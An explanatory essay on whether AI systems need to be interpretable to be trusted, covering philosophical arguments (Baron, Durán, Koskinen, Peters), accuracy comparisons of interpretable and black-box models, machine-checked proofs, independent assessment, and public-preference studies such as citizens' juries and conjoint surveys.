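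An explanation can help people judge whether a model's record will carry over to new cases. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* compares this to how scientists establish a phenomenon by varying their materials, instruments and conditions to see whether it persists. It proposes testing explanations of a model's outputs by experiment. If researchers confirm that a skin cancer model works by measuring the shape of moles, they have some reason to expect it to work with a camera that shows colours differently. Otherwise they would have to test the model again. This objection doesn't refute Baron's position, because testing again is often possible, but the record covers fewer cases than a general word like "reliable" suggests.

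Baron thinks there are reasons besides trust to want explanations. People need them to challenge decisions, such as a government's calculation of their welfare debts. Baron also suggests that society might be morally better off if people insisted on systems they could understand, even if those systems were somewhat less efficient.

### Durán's account of reliability

The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán has tried to specify what evidence people need to trust a model they cannot look inside. Durán and Nico Formanek introduced the theory, computational reliabilism, in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. Durán and Pozzi restate the theory and compare it with transparency in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025).

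According to the theory, people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Accuracy in tests is one part of the evidence for reliability. The rest includes whether the developers' validation methods suit the task, how the model or its data incorporate established scientific knowledge, and whether the results have survived debate and testing by other scientists.

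For example, the company BenevolentAI used machine learning to identify an existing drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had suggested the drug agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. This debate improved the evidence about the drug without anyone having to understand how the system had found it.

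Durán and Pozzi also think that transparency has a problem. People often explain a black box with a second program, which they need some reason to believe. If they use a third program to explain the second, they face the same question. They can stop only when they reach a program that humans can check for themselves, or decide to accept one without proof. This is a serious objection to post hoc explanations, but not to a readable rule like Rudin's for predicting arrests, which people can check directly.

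The standard of "more often than not" is too weak for many purposes, because a cancer test that was right 51 times out of 100 would meet it. Durán and Pozzi consider a generally reliable system that tells one cancer patient they are healthy. The theory still counts the system as reliable, but it is unclear whether doctors should keep using it as before or investigate first. Durán and Pozzi also warn that people may know only a few facts relevant to a system's reliability and give those too much weight.

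They do not think reliability is enough for trust either. They discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Jongsma also think doctors should rarely treat a reliable algorithm's output as sufficient reason for a diagnosis or prescription, and should interpret it using what they know about the patient.

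### Are human minds any less opaque?

Another argument for black boxes is that people cannot see inside each other's heads either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They suspect that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions.

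Zerilli and colleagues argue that the kind of justification people give for their decisions should be enough for algorithms too. They do not say that algorithms should be exempt from giving reasons. But people justify a decision by describing what they believed and what they were trying to achieve, and nobody asks them to describe their neurons. A law that demanded details of an algorithm's internal structure would, on this view, set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

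Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022) that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situations. They apply their conclusions to automated transport, among other things. Driving might call for a higher standard. A human driver who mistakes a lorry for open sky affects one car, and other people know roughly what human eyesight is like. If software makes the same mistake, every car that runs it may have the fault, and engineers need to know the cause before they can be confident they have fixed it.

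There is a similar dispute about science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that research depends on trust between scientists, because nobody can check everything their colleagues do. Scientists can trust a colleague who used a tool only if that colleague can take responsibility for the choices involved. When an opaque AI system classifies a large set of data, nobody can explain the criteria for individual classifications or guarantee that they are acceptable. The system can't take responsibility either, so Koskinen concludes that there is no rational basis for trust.

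Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that this standard would also rule out trusting human scientists. Peters imagines a specialist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The specialist points to protein deposits in a particular region and says that they have trained on thousands of scans and that their previous diagnoses have been highly accurate. These are good reasons to accept the diagnosis, although the specialist cannot rule out that something else unconsciously influenced it. Developers can offer similar reasons to trust an AI system by showing which features affected its output, describing its training and reporting its accuracy.

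Koskinen answers that post hoc explanations of an AI system are only rationalisations, not equivalent to scientists' public reasons. Peters replies that scientists' accounts of their own thinking may be rationalisations too, and that developers can test explanations of an AI system. For example, they can hide the features that an explanation highlights and see whether the model performs worse, or compare the results of several explanation methods. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof, but thinks that several together can provide good evidence.

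Peters rejects the demand for full transparency but does not hold that reliability is enough. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, Peters thinks the model should be accurate, verified by AI experts and designed with help from scientific experts. The developers should monitor and control it, and its explanations should be understandable and sufficiently faithful. Koskinen's view would also let developers disclaim responsibility for knowing whether their systems work properly, even though they choose the data, the training and the tests.

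Mitchell argues in *Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that opacity should not entirely prevent people from trusting AI, though there may be other reasons to distrust it. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, Mitchell compares AI with the intuition of human experts. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before they can say why, and colleagues may be right to heed the warning.

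The comparison with humans counts against the claim that trust always requires seeing the whole process, but it does not show that people and machines are equally easy to trust. Other people's minds are opaque, but they resemble our own, so many of their mistakes are easier to anticipate. People can also respond to questions. An article from Warwick Business School argues that people trust each other because they can justify themselves, respond to criticism and stay consistent, and that AI systems able to do something similar might deserve practical trust.

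Giving reasons can also change how a person behaves afterwards. In a 2023 paper, *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters argued that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than algorithms'. A manager who says they hire people for their experience is under some pressure to do so next time. A program that generates explanations for a separate model has no such effect on the model's later decisions. Developers could build a system that keeps its later decisions consistent with its stated reasons, but they would have to show that it does.

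### What a track record can establish

If people cannot look inside a model, its record is usually the first thing they can check. How much evidence they need depends on how rare failures must be. If a model handles *n* independent cases without a mistake, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 cases without a failure, people can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. To support a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million cases without a failure.

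The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 97 percent of patients with common symptoms and 77 percent of those with unusual symptoms. At a hospital where one patient in ten has unusual symptoms, its overall accuracy is 95 percent. At a specialist hospital where half the patients do, it is 87 percent. Someone who has only the overall figure won't expect this drop, but could predict it from separate figures for each group, without examining the model's internals.

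Separate figures do not help if the groups change, for example because a new treatment makes a dangerous symptom harmless. People can then discover the problem only from new results or by knowing why the model treats the symptom as dangerous. A record is most useful when outcomes arrive quickly and somebody is responsible for checking them.

### Outputs that people can check

When people can check an answer directly, the record of the model that produced it hardly matters. For example, the New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that OpenAI had released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from theoretical computer science, in October 2026.

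The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions on *n* variables that can each be true or false. Each condition involves three variables, such as "*x* is true or *y* is true or *z* is false", and the task is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis even the best method would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst cases. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which the hypothesis had ruled out. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

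According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or basic assumptions by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians can therefore accept the result without trusting the model or knowing how it found the result, though they still have to trust the checking software and make sure that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. Even a model that produced 99 faulty proofs for every correct one could be useful, because the checker would reject the faulty ones. The check also works just as well on problems unlike those the model has solved before.

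A correct answer may still leave out what people wanted. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They object to how companies use black boxes, not to the correctness of the proofs, and their argument is similar to Holm's point that a black box cannot supply understanding. A checked proof can still help people reach that understanding. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

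Few decisions come with anything like a machine-checked proof. Even in 3-SAT, a person can check a proposed solution by putting its values into the conditions, but has no equally simple way to confirm that no solution exists. A doctor can often check a suspected cancer with a biopsy, though this takes time and carries some risk. A court cannot check whether someone it has jailed would have committed another crime. Checking an answer also saves no work if it is as hard as producing one, so it is most useful as a substitute for transparency when answers are hard to find and easy to test.

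### Independent assessment

When users cannot check a system themselves, they can ask whether someone with no stake in it has. Two leading AI companies gave outsiders more access for such checks in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

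In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Arrangements like these can reduce secrecy, but even an assessor with full access to a large model would be unable to follow its computation from beginning to end. Assessors can use their access to check whether a company's tests were sound and whether its public statements match its internal evidence. They may also notice problems that the company had reasons to overlook, which partly answers Rudin's worry that sellers of black boxes have little incentive to look for faults.

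Unlike bank examiners, who usually work for a regulator with legal powers, these assessors have only the access that the companies agreed to give them. Readers of their reports have to consider what the agreed scope excluded and whether redactions or delays removed anything important.

Relying on independent assessment also requires trusting the assessor. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects opposing views on whether this works in medicine. One side says that patients trust technology that their doctors recommend, and that doctors can manage without a detailed explanation of every output if they are satisfied that the system is accurate. The other side says that trust does not transfer so easily. An assessor's approval is better evidence if the assessor has a record of finding faults, publishes its methods, and would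 lose something by being wrong.

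## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

London's warning that simpler models put patients at risk applies only where the simpler model is less accurate. In the pneumonia project, the readable formula was much less accurate than the neural network on one set of records and nearly as accurate on another. Results elsewhere are just as uneven, partly because researchers use different kinds of data and partly because they disagree about how simple a model must be to count as interpretable.

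### Why simple models can do well on tables

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about tables whose columns record things people already understand, such as age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that on such data, a logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network or a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees).

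On records from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model for predicting arrests raised false alarms and missed cases about as often as COMPAS. COMPAS is a weak benchmark, since experts designed it by hand, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at this task. In a 2018 contest, entrants had to build a black box to predict credit defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well on the contest data, and one that Rudin had helped to build won a prize.

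Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because analysts normally improve their data as they work. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included 1890s cable accounts and free-text repair tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about it, which improved predictions much more. The most accurate models they found were simple. This is a better argument for building an interpretable model than for deploying one, because a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the result.

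Rudin's technical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one for a given dataset. Limited data often cannot single out one best model. Random forests and neural networks work very differently, for example, but often score about the same. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though this is not guaranteed. The set should be large when outcomes depend heavily on chance, as rearrest does, and smaller when there is a complicated pattern and enough data to identify it.

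Even if a good simple model exists, somebody has to find it. The program behind the three-rule model, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computing and expertise to build, but thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high.

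### Comparisons across many datasets

The business school INSEAD published a summary of one large comparison, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* It reports that for almost 70 percent of nearly 100 datasets, a simple model could replace a black box without losing accuracy. In the study's own figures, however, the best black box beat the best simple model on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69 percent, so the simple model was at least as good on only 28. The gap was small on most datasets, so the summary may be counting small losses as no loss. Each type of model was far ahead on a few datasets.

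Rudin has proposed banning black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. Read strictly, the ban would have covered fewer than a third of these datasets, but it would have covered most of them if it allowed for a small loss of accuracy.

The researchers held the interpretable models to a strict limit of seven parts, such as rules or weights, because people can keep only about that many things in mind. The black boxes had the biggest advantage where no simple dividing line separated the two outcomes, and a smaller one where much of the data was irrelevant noise, which fits the Rashomon argument.

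The accuracy gap shrinks under a looser standard of interpretability. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven additive models against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model fits a curve for each input, showing how the prediction rises or falls with it, and adds up the results. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. But 30 curves are harder for a person to read than three rules, even though both models count as interpretable.

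An organisation may also have to try several interpretable methods before it knows how much accuracy it would lose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 real tables of data. Additive models and methods that search for a formula usually did best at predicting a number. No method was consistently ahead at choosing between two categories, and the properties of the data did not reliably predict which would win. The methods that did the most to keep the model small took much longer to train.

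Black boxes for tables have also improved. The INSEAD comparison did not include XGBoost, a popular method that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A newer black box, TabPFN, now often beats XGBoost. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, and its developers train it on many tables before it is used on a new one. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 tables and XGBoost 0.828. The developers' own report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), describes a newer version that outperformed carefully tuned tree methods on a collection of more than 100 business and healthcare tasks.

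Interpretable models are improving too. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tables that bases its predictions on features people can read. The network did better than older interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, matched XGBoost on two, and fell slightly behind it on another. Findings from 2022 or 2024 that the accuracy gap is small therefore need repeating with the newest models of both kinds.

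### When a small gap matters

Models that differ little in overall accuracy can differ more on the cases that matter most. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models for two public policy tasks. The first was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which of about 21,600 homes in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. On both tasks, the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy.

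It is easy to score well on overall accuracy here, because always predicting "no" would have been right about three times in four. Bell and colleagues also assumed that assessors could inspect only a quarter of the homes, and checked how many of each model's highest-ranked homes were above the threshold. About 85 percent were for the best black box, compared with about 78 percent for the best interpretable model. With the interpretable model, assessors would have wasted about 7 more inspections in every 100. On the student task, the best models of each kind tied at 77 percent.

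The loss can also be measured in money. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) used data from an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10-off promotion to a random subset of 176,961 households. Zhang looked for the most profitable targeting rule that a shop assistant could state in one sentence. The best rule with three conditions selected customers who had spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring, along with those who had spent little during the previous holiday promotion.

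This one-sentence rule earned 23 cents less per customer than the best black box, a difference of 7.5 percent. It earned 38 cents more per customer than sending the promotion to everyone, so it captured about 62 percent of the black box's 61-cent advantage over that approach. Whether the remaining 23 cents is negligible depends on the size of the business. With 10 million customers, it comes to $2.3 million for a month-long promotion.

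Zhang treats this as the cost of complying with a right to explanation, and calculates that a firm facing a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine might prefer to break the law. The calculation probably overstates the legal pressure. A $10 discount is probably too minor for the GDPR right to apply, and where it does apply, companies can still keep black boxes that they can explain honestly. Zhang also leaves out any customers who would resent a discount policy that nobody could explain.

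Zhang also proves that a firm does better to learn its simple rule directly from the data than to train a black box and then simplify it. However, on datasets where black boxes outperformed simple models, the INSEAD comparison found that simple models trained to imitate the black box were slightly more accurate, on average, than those trained on the original data. The two results are compatible because Zhang's proof concerns the best possible rule of a given kind, which ordinary training methods may miss. A black box can help those methods by filtering out noise.

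### Whether people understand the simple models better

Giving up accuracy for an interpretable model makes sense only if somebody can use what it reveals. Bell and colleagues tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, which was either a decision tree or a linear formula. They had to predict the model's output for a particular student or home and identify the input that most affected its output overall.

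People did about equally well with both kinds of model but rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the question at the top was the most important, even though the instructions indicated otherwise. Bell and colleagues suspect that the extra detail overwhelmed some participants. Everyone who saw a black box still received a summary of which facts influenced it most, and some also saw a chart of how each fact had affected the output.

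The experiment is good evidence that a readable model does not automatically make sense to the people who work with it. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, whose main concern is whether experts can find faults in a model, because nobody in the experiment looked for faults. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey and had nothing at stake. Some also misunderstood the question about the most important fact and answered for the individual case instead of the whole model.

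Bell and colleagues suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. But their survey did not test the most accurate black box, the XGBoost model with the seven-point lead. Participants instead saw a random forest, which was no better than the decision tree at picking out expensive homes.

### Images and language

When data comes in a table, people have already done much of the work of turning it into meaningful facts. A photograph is millions of numbers, and no single pixel shows whether there is a tumour. The model has to build its own features from combinations of pixels, and people struggle to interpret those features. Limiting the model to seven pixels would make it simple but useless. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only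 workable option for face recognition, medical images and chatbots.

Rudin thinks image models can still be interpretable in a different sense. One network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities to choose a species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so they are not post hoc explanations. But a neural network still determines what counts as similar, and a person cannot follow that step.

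The most ambitious attempt at an interpretable language model is Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which has about eight billion parameters. Its developers compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. Before the model produces a word, a layer expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder, so the score for each possible word can be split exactly into contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

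In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that their interpretable model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow as they increased computing power over a thousandfold range. If that continues, much larger models could be made interpretable in this way with little loss of performance.

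Steerling-8B is only partly interpretable, though. It learned some of its concepts without human labels, and the leftover part has no interpretation at all. Madsen and colleagues kept that part because removing it made the model noticeably less capable. The concept layer, which has only about 4 percent of the parameters, sits on top of an ordinary transformer, so people can see which concepts contributed to a word but not how the transformer arrived at them. No language model whose whole computation a person can follow comes close to today's large models, and even Steerling-8B has been compared only with models far smaller than the leading ones.

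### How much a reviewer can make up

An interpretable model can recover lost accuracy if it helps a human reviewer catch mistakes. Suppose a black box that nobody reviews gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, and an interpretable model gets 15 wrong. To match the black box, a reviewer of the interpretable model has to correct 10 of its 15 errors without changing any of its 85 correct answers. Each correct answer the reviewer wrongly changes requires another correction, so a reviewer who changes two has to fix 12 errors, and one who changes more than five cannot match the black box even by fixing all 15.

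The comparison changes if someone reviews the black box's output too, as a hospital probably would. Reviewers can catch some of its mistakes from their own knowledge of the case, without seeing how it works. If they correct one of its five errors, four remain, and the reviewer of the interpretable model has to correct 11 of its 15 to match that. If they correct three, the reviewer of the interpretable model has to correct 13. If reviewers catch the same share of both models' errors, more errors remain with the interpretable model, unless they catch every error. At 60 percent, for example, two errors remain with the black box and six with the interpretable model.

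The interpretable model therefore has to make the reviewer considerably better at catching errors, and researchers can establish whether it does only by testing reviewers with both models. It could also lead to fewer final errors if reviewers distrust the black box and overrule it when it is right. If a reviewer corrects one of the black box's errors but overrules four of its correct answers, 8 errors remain, and a reviewer using the interpretable model then needs to make only 7 corrections to match that total.

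Many of the accuracy gaps that researchers have found on tabular data are much smaller than 10 cases in 100. In the housing task, the best black box was wrong about 11 times in 100 and the best interpretable model about 12 times, so correcting one more of the interpretable model's errors per 100 homes would have closed the gap.

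## What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

Interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as black-box models, but when they are less accurate, someone has to decide whether the explanation is worth the lost accuracy. Researchers have asked the public to make this choice in several ways and got very different answers. In one study, about nine in ten people gave up the explanation to get a more accurate medical system. In another, people weighted explanation about four times as heavily as performance. Much of the difference comes from the options the researchers offered.

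### When an explanation costs nothing

Most people want explanations when no trade-off with accuracy is mentioned. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 members of the public in the US and UK. In the first, 170 Americans each read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a person. Representative samples from the US and UK later gave average ratings of about 3.7 across all uses.

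Parole and picture albums differ in many ways besides the stakes, so Study 2 varied the stakes within each use. Its 84 participants considered AI systems that allocate vaccines, send help after a hurricane, review insurance claims, hire staff and assign flight seats to standby passengers. Each use had four versions. With vaccines, the flu could be mild or deadly and the supply plentiful or scarce. Participants rated an explanation as 0.85 points more important on the five-point scale when the stakes were high, and 0.49 points more important when resources were scarce.

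Study 3A tested whether people care less about explanations when a model is more accurate. The 261 participants rated how important an explanation was for four models, which were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. Ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72. People therefore still want an explanation from a model that is right 90 percent of the time, at least when they don't have to give up anything to get one.

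People also seem to trust interpretable models more than black boxes even when little is at stake. Ashoori and Weisz (*In AI We Trust?*, 2019) gave 320 people two scenarios each, one about planning a customer's meals and one about setting the length of a prison sentence. The scenarios varied in several respects, including whether anyone could examine the model and understand exactly why it had made a decision. On a four-point scale of trustworthiness, processes with an interpretable model averaged 2.4 and those with a black box 2.1. One participant said an unexplained decision is much easier to bear when it concerns a taco rather than a life sentence, but the gap did not differ significantly between the meal and prison scenarios.

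Promising information about how developers had trained and tested the model had a slightly larger effect, raising the average from 2.0 to 2.4. This gives some support to defenders of black boxes who think evidence of testing can earn trust. But participants saw only a statement that test results would be available, not the results themselves. They also weren't told which kind of model was more accurate, so they may have assumed the interpretable one was at least as accurate.

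Doctors give similar answers. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88 percent preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

In Study 3B, Nussberger and colleagues asked 112 Americans to trade accuracy against explainability for the same five uses of AI. Participants set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they set it 0.36 points to the accuracy side of the middle. They set it 0.42 points further towards accuracy when the stakes were high than when they were low, and 0.30 points further when the resource was scarce than when it was plentiful. These figures imply that people were close to indifferent when the stakes were low and the resource was plentiful.

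The conditions that made people rate explanations as more important in Study 2 also made them more willing to give explanations up. These results are compatible because a deadly flu gives people more reason to want to know why an AI refused them a vaccine, and even more reason to want the AI to allocate vaccines correctly. Rating each feature separately does not show which one matters more to people.

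Study 3C repeated the test with a representative US sample of 1,344 people. Each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, so they could not compare a deadly flu with a mild one. The average preference for accuracy was about the same, at 0.32 points, but high stakes now added only 0.28 points and scarcity 0.15. Nussberger and colleagues describe these effects as extremely small. In a further experiment, the instructions did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, and scarcity no longer made a significant difference. People's sensitivity to the stakes seems to depend heavily on being able to compare different cases.

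The preference for accuracy was also mild. In both studies the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, so many answers must have been on the explanation side. That is surprising, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well people understand it. Participants probably used the slider to show roughly which feature they cared about more. The slider had no error rates, so we can't tell from their answers how many extra mistakes they would accept. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

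Nussberger and colleagues see a danger in the preference they found, because their participants were most willing to accept answers they didn't understand where an unforeseen failure would do the most damage. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls answers obtained without understanding "intellectual debt".

The two citizens' juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, had more definite options. In each of four scenarios, the 36 jurors chose among the same three systems, which differed in accuracy and in how fully they explained their results. A partial explanation would tell people which facts mattered but not how they affected the result. The table shows the votes for each system.

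| System | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below-expert accuracy, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Expert-level accuracy, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Better-than-expert accuracy, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The unexplained system received 86 percent of the votes for strokes and 92 percent for kidneys, but only 25 percent for recruitment and 22 percent for criminal justice. High stakes alone cannot account for the difference, since a criminal justice decision can also change someone's life.

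The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. In the medical scenarios, they thought mainly about saving lives and avoiding wasted kidneys. Some compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came out. They also thought an explanation would add little to a stroke diagnosis, because doctors do not normally give one now. In recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best person for a job, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, some thought the data was too subjective for accuracy to mean much, and others doubted that an AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. Some jurors may therefore have voted for explanation because they did not believe the accuracy figures, since a juror who doubts that a system is better than an expert sees no loss in rejecting it.

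The results call for caution for other reasons too. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from job applicants or defendants. The recruitment result also differed by city. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

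A larger experiment found a much weaker form of the same tendency in medicine. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, had 468 people choose one of three systems on behalf of an organisation. The first was 75 percent accurate and fully transparent, the second was 85 percent accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95 percent accurate with no transparency. The systems were for diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme, and each participant considered only one of these uses.

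The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and about 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Odds ratios can make differences in people's choices seem larger than they are. The published model implies that about 43 percent of people would choose the most accurate system in medicine and about 29 percent in hiring. Even in medicine, more than half would accept at least 10 extra errors per 100 cases in return for some transparency.

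The jurors were far more willing than the online participants to do without an explanation. One reason may be that an undetected stroke, unlike an eye disease, can kill within hours. The experiment's instructions also described all three systems as already in use elsewhere, which could have made 75 percent accuracy seem acceptable. The jurors had five days to think, while the online participants took about seven minutes for the whole study.

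Hunsicker and colleagues varied the system's use and two other factors, which together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in choices. Choices differed much more among people who had considered the same use than between uses. People who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, and those who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency, but they were asked about these traits after choosing, so the choice may have influenced their answers. Describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate lowered people's trust in the system they had picked but did not significantly change which one they picked.

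### Why conjoint surveys can point the other way

In a Danish survey by Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, explanation seemed to matter far more than performance. The survey used conjoint analysis, a method from market research. Researchers show people several versions of a product that differ in many features at once and ask which they would choose, rather than asking how much they value each feature. After enough choices, they can estimate how much each feature contributed. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* describes the method as less prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound good.

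The 1,027 Danes, a sample designed to represent the adult population, each made 12 choices. Each time, they picked one of three AI systems for use in hospitals or rejected them all. The systems differed in six attributes, each with two or three levels. The analysis gives each level a score, called a part-worth, which is higher the more that level attracts people. The table shows the four attributes that mattered most.

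| Attribute | Published weight | Part-worth of each level |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the decision | 46.8% | Physician 1.900; system −1.900 |
| Explanation | 27.3% | As explainable as a physician's decision 1.106; less explainable −0.270; no explanation −0.836 |
| Testing for discrimination | 14.8% | Tested 0.602; not tested −0.602 |
| Performance | 6.6% | Significantly better than a physician 0.267; somewhat better 0.052; equally good −0.319 |

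Adding up a system's part-worths gives its overall appeal. Suppose two systems differ only in explanation and performance. One is significantly better than a physician but offers no explanation, which gives 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. The other is as good as a physician and equally explainable, which gives −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787. In the standard model of such choices, a person with these average values picks the second system with probability

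1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.787 + 0.569)) ≈ 0.80

If the second system is less explainable than a physician, its total falls to −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. The two systems are then almost equally attractive, so people would choose each about half the time.

This accounts for part of the conflict with the citizens' juries. The jurors could not choose the option that Danes liked best, a physician's accuracy with a physician's level of explanation. They could have expert-level accuracy only with a partial explanation. Even so, based on the Danish figures, one would expect a roughly even split between that system and the unexplained one, but the jurors preferred the unexplained one by 31 votes to 5 and 33 to 2. The remaining gap may come from the days of discussion, or from the different scenarios and descriptions.

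The weights in the table are easy to misread as a measure of how much people care about performance in general. An attribute's weight depends on the distance between its best and worst levels in the survey:

weight = range of the attribute's part-worths ÷ sum of the ranges of all attributes

The range is 1.106 + 0.836 = 1.942 for explanation and 0.267 + 0.319 = 0.586 for performance. This formula gives weights of 24.6 percent for explanation, 7.4 percent for performance and 48.1 percent for responsibility. The published weights differ slightly because they match a calculation that uses only each attribute's highest part-worth, but the order is the same.

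Performance had a short range partly because the survey offered no system worse than a physician. Ploug and colleagues left such systems out because they thought hospitals would not introduce them, but they acknowledge that including them would probably have changed the weight. If "worse than a physician" had scored about 1.36 below "equally good", performance would have had the same range as explanation. A drop of that size does not seem large for a worse diagnosis, since it is roughly the difference in score between an explanation as good as a physician's and a poorer one.

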